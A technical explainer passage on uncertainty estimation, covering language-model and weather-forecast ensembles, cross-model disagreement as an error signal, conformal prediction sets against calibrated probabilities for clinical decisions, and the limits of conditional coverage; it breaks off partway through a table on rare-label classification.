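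Third, many companies now publish language models that anyone can run. A developer who wants an ensemble of five models no longer has to train any of them and only needs the computing power to run them.

A single language model can also serve as an ensemble, because its output is partly random and its answers can differ when the same question is repeated. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten samples require ten generations, and they measure how consistent the model is rather than how reliable it is.

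Training models to reason before they answer appears to widen that gap. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a language model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% on 500 mathematics problems. It rose in all ten comparisons across both sizes and five benchmarks. The model made fewer errors overall, but those that remained were more likely to be mistaken for consensus.

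*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude models. On 48 difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 58%. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent and scored 63%, a lead of about two questions that could be chance. The gap between Opus's 88% and 58% is much larger, and more worrying for anyone who treats a repeated answer as evidence that the answer is right.

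### Weather forecasting

Weather agencies have the longest experience with ensembles. They never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting state can grow into large errors in the forecast. A single forecast gives only one possible future, so agencies run an ensemble of many. The forecast is uncertain for the places and days on which the runs diverge.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble called ENS, made up of 50 altered copies of its physics-based model. As Cheon describes, the centre makes some changes to the starting state to target the fastest-growing errors and others to reflect uncertainty in the observations. It also randomly changes the model's physics during the run. The members therefore differ both because the starting data are uncertain and because the model is imperfect.

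Machine-learned ensembles produce spread in other ways. Google DeepMind's GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) starts each step of a forecast from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCast's successor, FGN, which uses four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty and random changes inside each network to represent aleatoric uncertainty.

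#### Checking spread against error

Forecasters divide the typical spread of an ensemble by the typical error of its average to get the spread–skill ratio, which should be 1. A ratio of 0.5 means the members lie half as far apart as they should, so the ensemble is overconfident.

A second check, the rank histogram, uses the same counting argument as the fuse example in the previous section. If the real temperature is indistinguishable from the forecasts of 50 ensemble members, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps between and on either side of them, so it should fall outside the whole ensemble only about 4% of the time. If it falls outside more often, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is overconfident.

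Price and colleagues found that GenCast usually passed both tests. They also built an ensemble from GraphCast, a model that produces a single forecast, by changing only its starting state. That ensemble's ratio stayed below 1 and its histogram was U-shaped, even after they added more disturbances, so varying the input of one model did not capture enough of the uncertainty in its forecasts.

The newer ensembles come very close to the target. Alet and colleagues report a ratio close to 1 at all lead times for FGN, and Cheon reports an average of 0.99 over forecasts of one to ten days.

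A ratio of 1 is not sufficient, because it is an average. An ensemble with the same spread every day could achieve it without showing which days are risky. Cheon therefore also looked at where the spread grows. Over three days it grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50 degrees north and only 1.5 at the equator. This pattern, which nothing in the training specified, closely followed a standard physical measure of where small disturbances amplify (a correlation of 0.91).

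Forecasters also use a score that takes account of accuracy and spread together, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For members x₁ to x_N and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = (average of |xᵢ − y|) − ½ (average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j, including i = j).

Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. Two members at 18 and 22 have an average error of 2 and score 2 − 1 = 1. Two members both at 18 have the same average error but no spread, so they score 2. Members at 10 and 30 score 10 − 5 = 5, so exaggerating the spread makes the score worse. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error.

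By this measure, GenCast beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. FGN then improved on GenCast by an average of 6.5%. Cheon's ensemble, which needs much less compute, scored 8.3% better than ENS on the main variables in 2022, though FGN still scored 6.3% better than Cheon's.

#### Lead time

It is harder to establish how much earlier an ensemble warns than a single forecast, because the clearest gains in lead time come from comparing better ensembles with weaker ones. Alet and colleagues found that FGN's average cyclone track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, a gain of roughly 24 hours. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that predicts rain from radar images. For the most intense rainfall, its six-hour forecasts were as skilful as the leading generative competitor's three-hour forecasts, doubling the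 time available for a flash-flood warning.

Cheon found that an ensemble's average predicted upper-air temperature, wind and pressure patterns more accurately than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast at every lead time, and more accurately than GraphCast from day four. This supports running several forecasts, but it is weaker support for using their spread as a warning, because averaging smooths out details on which the members differ and so reduces the error even if nobody looks at the spread.

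The heatwave of July 2022 shows why the spread is useful. On 19 July, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record, and England and northern France were 9.35 degrees warmer than normal. Cheon's ensemble, run afterwards on data from five days earlier, gave an average forecast of 7.7 degrees above normal. That was too low, but the members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 degrees, and the true value was well within that range. Even eight days ahead, the middle forecast was more than 6 degrees above normal, and the range containing 90% of the members included the actual value. A health service could have seen that severe heat was coming and that it might be worse than the central forecast.

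Success in forecasting one heatwave could be luck, so Cheon also tested the ensemble's probabilities of unusual heat, cold and wind throughout 2022. They were better forecasts than the long-run frequency of such events up to nine and a half days ahead.

These probabilities help when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose preparing for extreme heat costs a twentieth as much as the harm it would prevent. By the rule from the first section, the authorities should prepare whenever the chance exceeds 5%, or once three of 50 members predict such heat. A single forecast of the most likely weather would give no warning at that point. At that cost ratio, Price and colleagues calculated that GenCast's day-ahead forecasts of extreme heat were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ENS, measured as the improvement over knowing only the long-run frequency.

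The share of ensemble members that predict an event may need calibration before it can be used as a probability. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) describes a model that converts the uncalibrated output of an American ensemble for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind into skilful probabilities two to six hours ahead. The model is trained on past forecasts and outcomes.

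Fifty members may also miss the worst possibilities. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) used a machine-learned model to generate 7,424 versions of that summer. Over 30% of the world's land, the hottest versions exceeded what statisticians would have extrapolated from smaller conventional ensembles. Because those extremes never occurred, the result shows what small ensembles leave out but doesn't confirm that the larger one was right. Ensembles of this size are at least practical now, since Cheon's 51 forecasts for the next 15 days take 69 seconds on one chip.

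Weather forecasting is a favourable case for ensembles because outcomes arrive within days. Forecasters can compare an ensemble's spread with its error hundreds of times a year and correct it if it is overconfident. Most people who use a language model never get a comparable record of spread and error.

### Disagreement between language models

A language model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain by any measure based on its own output. Another company's model, trained on different data, may give a different answer. Several studies from 2026 test whether such disagreement reveals errors that the first model's own uncertainty does not.

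Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score how similar sampled answers are in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the answers of other models. Its inconsistency with itself is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and its total uncertainty is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The difference of 0.55 is the uncertainty that can be detected only by comparing its answers with those of other models.

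To make the comparison fair, both methods used ten answers. Self-consistency took all ten from a single model, and total uncertainty took two from each of five models made by different companies. On ten tasks, total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better on average. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining facts from several documents and by 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, the wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement with other models. On short factual questions, total uncertainty also raised the AUROC for larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

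Cross-model disagreement worked best when added to self-consistency. When a program declined to answer the 20% of trivia questions it ranked most uncertain, it answered 69.0% of the rest correctly using self-consistency, 61.8% using cross-model disagreement alone and 70.2% using the sum of the two. On questions that require combining several documents, the figures were 66.2%, 67.2% and 69.2%. A large gain in AUROC can therefore amount to a gain of one to three percentage points in accuracy.

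Disagreement among models is most informative when a question has one right answer, because good models then agree on it while weak models' answers vary. It is less informative for a task like summarizing a news article, where two models can write different summaries that are both acceptable.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a way to consult another model with less computation. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything itself, and a program records the probability that the second model assigns to each word of that answer. In their example, a model asked when the United States entered the Second World War confidently answers "1942". A second model gives that year a low probability, which flags the error.

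On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. The next table compares the method with two that need more computation. Its results are averaged over pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

| Signal | Extra work per answer | Exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia without documents | School mathematics |
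|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise at the answer | One reading | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | One generation | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples from the first model | Ten generations, plus a comparison of meanings | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Consulting a second model clearly worked better than repeated sampling on the exam questions, but the two methods did equally well on trivia. The figure for mathematics, 0.90, is high partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs of models. If the second model is much better at mathematics, its disagreement is strong evidence of an error, but a consumer might do better to simply use its answer.

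The exam questions are better evidence that the second model's difference from the first matters, as well as its strength. On those questions, the accuracy gap between the models had no clear relation to how well the signal worked, and some of the best results came from models of similar size made by different developers. On trivia with supporting documents, however, a stronger second model helped. In one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the second model's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana did not test second models weaker than the first, though anyone checking the best available model would have to use one.

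Computer programs offer a cleaner test because one can run them to see whether they behave alike. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had two models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each write six programs per problem, then looked at easy contest problems on which at least three programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically and were wrong on 31% of these problems for GLM and 49% for Qwen. When three programs came from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%, because five programs can then match only if both models make the same mistake.

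Wei and colleagues then grouped programs by their behaviour and computed the pooled entropy, which equals the models' average entropy plus the disagreement between them, as in the mole example. They used this entropy to decide which programs to accept, with a threshold that let through at most 5% of the failures. The method accepted 40% of the correct cases with 12 programs from Qwen3-8B alone, and 72% with six from each model.

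Combining models from different families again helped more than combining models from the same family. Adding a model from another family strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and correctness from −0.67 to −0.74 for Qwen3-8B, while pairing two Qwen models strengthened it only from −0.69 to −0.70. For gpt-oss-120B, one of the largest models tested, adding a smaller model from the same family brought essentially no improvement.

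All three studies find that consulting a second model catches some errors that a model repeats with confidence. But most of the models they tested are small, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. The section on shared errors considers whether today's best models still differ enough in their mistakes for this to work.

### Calibrating the spread

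A spread of two degrees does not say how often the truth lies within two degrees of the forecast. Conformal calibration can supply that rate. The developer scales each error as in the previous section, with the ensemble's spread s as its expected size:

score = |true value − average prediction| / s.

For 90% coverage, the developer sets the threshold q as before, and the interval for a new case is the average prediction plus or minus q × s.

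Suppose q is 2.1 and the ensemble predicts a temperature of 20 degrees. If s is 0.5, the interval is 20 ± 1.05, or 18.95 to 21.05. If s is 2, the interval is 20 ± 4.2, or 15.8 to 24.2.

The developer can also use q to check the ensemble's spread. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to s, q would be about 1.64. A value of 2.1 suggests that the members' predictions are too close together and that their spread should be about 28% larger. Calibration applies this correction to every interval.

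*Conformal Prediction for Ensembles* (Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari, 2024) points out that the coverage guarantee holds for any score, so it holds even if the ensemble's spread is a poor guide to error. If the spread were unrelated to error, some easy cases would get wide intervals and some hard cases narrow ones, but overall coverage would still be 90%.

When members agree on a wrong value, s is tiny, so the interval around the mistake is tiny too. Calibration can then keep average coverage at 90% only by using a larger q, which widens the intervals everywhere else. A developer can reduce this problem by adding a small constant to s, so that no interval shrinks to zero width.

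Dividing by the spread reduces the ensemble to two numbers, its average and s. That loses information when some members are more reliable than others, for instance because one uses images and another uses clinical notes. One could instead build a prediction set for each member and keep the labels that appear in enough of the sets, but the merged sets tend to be larger than necessary. Ochoa Rivera and colleagues keep a separate nonconformity score for each member, so a candidate answer in a two-member ensemble becomes a point on a plane. They use part of the calibration set to fit a boundary to the shape of the cloud of points, and the rest to decide how far to expand it. The final set contains every answer whose point falls inside the expanded boundary. In their experiments this gave smaller sets than other ways of combining members, but it requires splitting the labelled cases between the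 two steps.

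## Prediction sets or calibrated probabilities: which serves a decision better

The better uncertainty signal for a doctor choosing an action depends on the doctor's goal. Calibrated probabilities are better for minimizing the average loss over many decisions, while prediction sets are better if the doctor wants to promise that the loss will rarely exceed a stated limit.

Either goal requires a loss for every combination of action and diagnosis. Suppose a patient's skin lesion is either melanoma or psoriasis, which is chronic but much less dangerous. A missed melanoma has a loss of 100 units, and a needless referral has a loss of 5.

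| Action | Cost if melanoma | Cost if psoriasis |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0 | 5 |
| Do not refer | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of melanoma is p, not referring costs 100p on average and referring costs 5(1−p). The two are equal when p is 5/105, so a doctor who wants the lowest average cost should refer whenever p exceeds about 4.8%. (The rule in the first section gave 5% because it charged for every referral, including the necessary ones.)

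### The argument for sets

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study an agent who wants a guarantee. For each patient x, the agent chooses an action a(x) and states a limit c(x) on its cost. The limits must hold with probability at least 1−α:

P(cost of a(X) ≤ c(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Subject to that, the agent wants the limits to be as low as possible on average. (The paper works with utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed. In finance, a limit of this kind is called value at risk.)

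Their main theorem is that, with the best possible prediction sets, the agent's average limit on loss is as low as any policy can achieve. The agent designs a set C(x) for each patient, with coverage of at least 1−α, and then applies a worst-case rule, choosing the action whose highest loss among the diagnoses in the set is lowest.

The proof converts each solution into the other. The first direction starts with any actions and limits that satisfy the guarantee, and each patient's set contains every diagnosis for which the chosen action's loss is at most the limit. The set then contains the true diagnosis exactly when the loss stays within the limit, so coverage is at least 1−α. The chosen action's loss never exceeds the limit within the set, so the worst-case rule does at least as well. (If a set is empty, the agent adds a diagnosis for which some action has the lowest possible loss.) The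 other direction starts with the sets, chooses actions by the worst-case rule, and uses the chosen action's highest loss within each set as the limit. The limit holds whenever the set contains the true diagnosis.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the losses and the true distribution of diagnoses. Its guarantee, like marginal coverage, holds on average over patients. For real data, Kiyani and colleagues provide Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), an algorithm that estimates the best sets from a model's probabilities and then calibrates those sets. RAC's guarantee requires only exchangeability, but how low the limits are depends on the quality of the model's probabilities.

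A separate result applies when a doctor receives a set that someone else designed and knows only its coverage. If α is below one half, the worst-case rule gives the best guarantee across all the distributions that this coverage permits. Under one of these distributions, the true diagnosis is always the most harmful one in the set, so no other rule has a better guarantee.

The theorem shows that a set can give this agent all the information it needs. The true probabilities would also be enough, since the agent could compute the same policy directly from them. The theorem does not apply to every conformal set, because the sets in the proof depend on the agent's losses, whereas a standard set depends only on the model's scores.

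Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. They compared it with the "best response", which picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the model's calibrated probabilities. The best response had the highest average utility but took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α at 2%, RAC cut that figure to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

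Much of that contrast comes from the utilities. Taking no action scored 10 for a healthy person and 0 for a COVID-19 patient, while further testing scored 4 and 8. If those are the only two possibilities, taking no action has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that regards a missed case as a disaster would choose different utilities, and the best response would then be to test more patients.

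### Extending the argument

Value at risk ignores how bad the excluded cases are. With α at 5%, the agent can disregard a 2% chance of melanoma whether missing it costs 100 or 100,000. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the expected cost under the least favourable distribution that the coverage allows. For a given set and action, that expected cost is

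worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The least favourable distribution gives the costliest diagnosis outside the set a probability of α and the costliest one inside it the rest.

Suppose the set contains only psoriasis. Under the earlier worst-case rule, the doctor does not refer. Under the new rule, not referring has a loss of 100α and referring has a loss of 5, so the doctor refers whenever α exceeds 5%. With 90% coverage, the doctor would refer every patient, because the rule allows for a 10% chance of melanoma even when the model gives it a probability near zero. A clinic with these losses needs coverage above 95% before its sets can change decisions. The theory also assumes that coverage holds for each patient separately, which conformal prediction cannot generally guarantee.

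Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the penalties for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew. Their own method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, and its average loss nearly matched that of the best response. Acting on probabilities therefore still did well on average when the penalties reflected the danger of a mistake.

Unlike a referral, which does not change the diagnosis, a treatment can change the outcome. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, build a separate set of possible outcomes for each action and choose the action whose set has the best worst case. Even if each action's sets have 90% coverage, coverage can be lower for the actions chosen. Suppose two creams' sets each miss the true outcome for 10% of patients, a different 10% for each cream, and a set that misses always looks so favourable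 that the doctor chooses that cream. The doctor would then rely on a misleading set for 20% of patients, and coverage of the actual outcomes would fall to 80%.

Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome that follows the chosen action, and prove that well-designed sets again match the best possible policy. Their method needs records of past actions and the probability with which each action was chosen. On data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, it guaranteed a higher average utility than RAC, which builds one set for all actions.

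Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, consider decisions made one after another, with the outcome known after each. Their method, Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction (DCP), widens later prediction sets when a set omits the true label and narrows them slightly otherwise, so long-run coverage approaches the target on any stream of data. It also uses past outcomes to correct the estimated probability of each label outside the set, and so combines prediction sets with calibrated probabilities.

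The researchers tested DCP on four problems in which each unit of needless protection adds a loss of 1 and each unit of missing protection adds a loss of 9. The table gives the average loss for DCP and three alternatives. One alternative, Direct Loss Adaptation, uses past errors to correct the predicted loss of each action, without prediction sets.

| Decision | Best response | Direct Loss Adaptation | Standard online sets | DCP |
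|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut electricity use before a price spike | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Flag a consumer complaint for review | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| Issue an air-quality warning | 2.852 | 2.823 | 3.248 | 2.749 |
| Protect against a river flood | 0.834 | 0.823 | 2.849 | 0.769 |

DCP had the lowest loss on all four problems, but standard online sets did worse than the best response on three. On electricity and complaints, where the model predicted the costly event too often, Direct Loss Adaptation achieved over four-fifths of DCP's improvement without sets. On the other two problems, DCP's lead over Direct Loss Adaptation was small enough to be due to chance. So most of the clear gains came from learning from outcomes, which is possible with either signal.

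### The argument for probabilities

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a doctor who sees a forecast of 2% can work out the actual average loss from each action across all patients with that forecast. Choosing the action with the lowest average loss does at least as well, on average, as any other rule based on the forecast alone.

People who assign different losses to the same errors can also use the same forecast. A doctor who assigns a loss of 1,000 to a missed melanoma would refer patients when the predicted probability is above 0.5% instead of 4.8%, without asking the developer to change anything. A prediction set designed for one doctor's losses may mislead another doctor. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one signal can serve many risk-averse users with different losses.

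Hullman and colleagues compare signals by their value of information, which is how much a signal lowers an ideal user's expected loss compared with taking the best single action for everyone. They use expected loss because a good decision can have a bad outcome. A doctor who refers a patient with a 40% chance of melanoma has decided well, even if the lesion turns out to be psoriasis.

By this measure, no signal is worth more than the true probability of each diagnosis given everything the doctor can observe. A calibrated forecast can provide that probability only if the doctor knows nothing relevant that the model does not. In that case, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions, although a clinic may keep a doctor involved for liability reasons.

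### Two patients with the same set

Suppose the model correctly gives one patient a 2% chance of melanoma and another a 40% chance, with psoriasis as the only alternative. The clinic uses standard sets with 99% coverage, and calibration has put the cut-off for including a diagnosis at a probability of 1.5%. Both patients therefore get the set {melanoma, psoriasis}.

The doctor refers both patients under the worst-case rule, because the loss is at most 5 with a referral but can reach 100 without one. A doctor using the expected-loss rule refers only the patient at 40%.

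For 1,000 patients with a 2% probability of melanoma and 1,000 with a 40% probability, the worst-case rule leads to 980 needless referrals in the first group and 600 in the second, for a total cost of 7,900. The expected-cost rule avoids the 980 referrals but misses 20 melanomas, for a total cost of 5,000. Some clinics would gladly make 980 extra referrals to find 20 cancers, and they should set the cost of a missed melanoma above 100. At 1,000, the expected-cost rule would also refer everyone.

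Without any signal, the best single action for these 2,000 patients is to refer them all, at a cost of 7,900. Using the probability lowers the cost to 5,000, so its value is 2,900, or 1.45 per patient. The set has no value within this group because every patient receives the same one, although it may help separate this group from other patients.

Sets designed for this decision would do better. With α at 1%, the developer could drop melanoma from the sets of patients with a 2% probability of it. The sets would then miss 20 of 2,000 diagnoses, or exactly 1%, and the worst-case rule would lead to the same decisions as the expected-cost rule. But the developer would need both the probabilities and the doctor's costs to build those sets.

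### Other ways to use a set

The worst-case rule is only one way to use a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies a person might follow, but they conclude that the best use of a set is not fully defined for someone who wants the lowest average loss, because a set doesn't rank its members.

An ideal user who knew exactly how images relate to diagnoses would act on the probabilities of 2% and 40%, and would learn nothing from the prediction set. A user who knew only how often each diagnosis occurs with each prediction set would act on the average for these patients, 21%, and refer both.

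Other users treat the set as a check on what they already believe. Suppose the set lists melanoma and psoriasis, and a doctor's experience in general practice suggests a 1% chance of melanoma, 24% of psoriasis and 75% of something else. The doctor might divide the 99% coverage between the two listed diagnoses in proportion to those beliefs. Melanoma would then get 1/25 of 99%, or about 4%, and the doctor would refer neither patient. This wrongly treats average coverage as the probability that this particular set contains the correct diagnosis. In a variant of this strategy, the doctor also considers diagnoses similar to those in the set, such as eczema when psoriasis is listed.

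A set can also narrow the choice. Some people may treat every listed diagnosis as equally likely, which gives melanoma 50% and leads to two referrals. A busy doctor might instead use the list to decide what to look for, and use the time saved to tell melanoma from psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues model this as a trade-off between better decisions and the effort of examining every possibility. Narrowing the choice may be the strongest practical reason to use sets when there are hundreds of possible labels.

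| How the doctor uses the set | Probability of melanoma acted on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows how images relate to diagnoses | 2% and 40% | Refer only the patient at 40% |
| Knows past outcomes for each set | 21% for both | Refer both |
| Rescales earlier beliefs to fit the set | About 4% for both | Refer neither |
| Treats listed diagnoses as equally likely | 50% for both | Refer both |
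| Guards against the worst listed diagnosis | None | Refer both |

The two informed users at the top of the table set the limits on what anyone can achieve. Whether the other strategies improve on ignoring the set depends on the case, and some can do worse. A later section covers experiments on which of these strategies people follow.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the model reports a 2% chance of melanoma for a patient whose true chance is 8%. A doctor who trusts the number does not refer, and the expected loss is 8, compared with 4.6 for referral. A doctor who applies the worst-case rule to the set {melanoma, psoriasis} refers, which is the better decision. If the model reports 8% and the truth is 2%, a doctor using either signal refers, and the expected loss is 4.9, compared with 2 for not referring.

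An error in a probability matters only when it puts the probability on the wrong side of the threshold. Reporting 40% instead of 25% doesn't change the decision, but a small error near 4.8% can reverse it. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which protecting against a storm costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent. A forecast of 15% triggers protection, but if the true chance is 5%, protecting has about twice the expected loss of doing nothing (0.95 against 0.45).

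Sets built from the same model can fail too. If the model reports 0.5% for the patient whose true chance is 8%, the set leaves out melanoma because it falls below the 1.5% cut-off, and the worst-case rule then gives no protection. Calibration limits how often sets omit the true diagnosis overall, but if 1% of a clinic's patients have melanoma, sets with 99% coverage could miss every one of them.

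A developer can also recalibrate the probabilities on labelled cases. Doing this for every diagnosis at once is hard. Hullman and colleagues note that the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of labels. A clinic that only has to decide on referral can avoid this problem by calibrating only the probability of melanoma. It can then measure the average remaining gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, which puts an upper bound, though often a loose one, on the extra loss from trusting the probabilities.

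### When the doctor knows more than the model

A model given only a photograph cannot take the patient's history into account. Suppose the patient with a 2% probability of melanoma reports that the patch has grown steadily for months, and suppose this history is five times as common with melanoma as with psoriasis. If the photograph and the history are independent given the diagnosis, the doctor can multiply the odds of 2 to 98 by five. This gives odds of 10 to 98, or a probability of about 9%, which is enough for a referral.

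The patient at 40% may report that the patch has cleared and returned since childhood. If that history is twenty times as common with psoriasis as with the condition that needs referral, the odds of that condition fall from 40:60 to 2:60, a probability of about 3%, and the doctor need not refer. A doctor who followed either original number without adjusting it would have made the wrong decision.

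The set gives the doctor no probability to adjust for each patient's history. Under the worst-case rule, the doctor refers both patients unless something rules melanoma out entirely. If an earlier biopsy has done so, the doctor can cross melanoma off the list, and the set works as well as the probability.

Doctors rarely know such ratios, and they may count the same evidence twice if the history reflects something already visible in the photograph. As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues describe a probability calibrated to the model's and the doctor's predictions together. A clinic could record both predictions before each biopsy. If the model gave 2% and the doctor 20% in 200 past cases, and 18 of those patients had melanoma, the next patient with the same pair of predictions would get a combined estimate of 9%.

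Even a calibrated forecast of 2% does not show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar lesions or almost none. Hullman and colleagues argue that this difference matters when the doctor can postpone the decision and gather more information. Neither calibration nor a standard prediction set is designed to reveal this difference, so a doctor who can wait may also want to know how much several models disagree.

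## Does the coverage guarantee hold for the case at hand?

Suppose 80% of a clinic's skin pictures are easy to read and 20% are hard. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 97% of the easy pictures and 62% of the hard ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%. The clinic has the marginal coverage it asked for, but a patient with a hard picture has a 38% chance of getting a prediction set that omits the right diagnosis.

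*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those patients are few and the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

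A patient would prefer conditional coverage, meaning that the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time among patients with the same features.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

Vovk proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapting a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. The proof changes the data distribution in a region where the clinic has no data, so the clinic cannot detect the change.

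Suppose a method guaranteed 90% conditional coverage for every distribution, and a clinic calibrated it on 1,000 pictures. One patient's picture belongs to a group of pictures so similar that only one picture in a million falls in the group. The chance that any calibration picture falls in it is about 0.1%. Suppose also that a second world differs from the first only in that every lesion in this group is a melanoma. The clinic would almost certainly collect the same data in both worlds, so the method would give the patient the same set. In the second world, that set must include melanoma at least 90% of the time. The method must therefore include melanoma about 90% of the time in the first world too, even if the patient's lesion is plainly harmless.

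The same argument applies to every other diagnosis and almost every other patient. A classifier choosing among eight diagnoses would have to list at least 7.2 of them on average, and an interval for a numerical answer would usually be infinitely long. A program that ignored the picture could do as well by listing all eight diagnoses 90% of the time and none the rest of the time.

The argument fails if identical inputs recur. A model that uses only a patient's sex and age band receives the same input for many patients, and the developer can calibrate on those patients alone. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, gives one other exception, which is to know the true distribution or postulate one, as Bayesian statisticians do. If developers assume that outcomes change smoothly between similar patients, they can achieve conditional coverage as the data grow without limit, but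 not with a sample of fixed size. Predicting only the average or median outcome of patients with given features does not avoid the problem, since *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for both.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% marginal coverage. The sets then miss 0.5% of all patients, and even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, that tenth would still have 95% coverage. But these sets are usually far larger than sets with 95% marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that, when features vary continuously, no method can do essentially better than this crude one. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) likewise describes this kind of subgroup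 coverage as a trivial consequence of ordinary coverage. The difficulty arises because the requirement applies to every subgroup of that size, including ones no doctor would think of.

Some medical writing describes conformal prediction as if it had overcome this limit. Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that calls for reliable advice for each patient and recommends conformal prediction as a tool that "can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is easy to make because the set does depend on the patient's own picture, but the 90% is still an average over patients. Hullman also found papers that treat the nonconformity score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as though it made the method robust to distribution shift. Other papers wrongly dismiss all conformal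 methods because the simplest one guarantees only an average.

### Coverage for chosen groups

A developer who defines the groups in advance can guarantee coverage in each one. Mondrian conformal prediction does this by sorting the calibration cases into groups and computing a separate threshold for each. In the opening example, the threshold would loosen for hard pictures, making their lists longer, and tighten for easy ones, making their lists shorter. Both groups would then have at least 90% coverage.

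Each group needs its own calibration cases, and Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100. A clinic that divided its patients by sex, five age bands and six skin types would have 60 groups and would need at least 6,000 labelled cases.

Groups can also overlap, since a patient may be both over 70 and dark-skinned. Barber and colleagues handle this by using the largest threshold among the groups that the patient belongs to. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general condition from recent work. The developer picks a function h of the input and requires

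E[h(X) × (1{Y is in the set} − (1−α))] = 0,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the condition says that coverage among patients over 70 is exactly 1−α. A method can meet the condition for several functions at once, but someone still has to choose them.

The groups can also be the true labels, which lets a clinic ask for 90% coverage among patients who have melanoma. A new patient's label is unknown, so the program tests each candidate label against the threshold computed from calibration cases with that label. Vovk tried this on a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and an intended error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, ordinary calibration missed the true label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each label, both rates were about 5.1%.

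#### Rare labels

Separate thresholds become less practical when there are many labels and some are rare. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) tested a plant classifier on 1,081 species, a few with thousands of pictures and many with only a handful. The table gives their results for sets with a target of 90% marginal coverage.

| Method | Average number of species listed | Species covered at most half the time |
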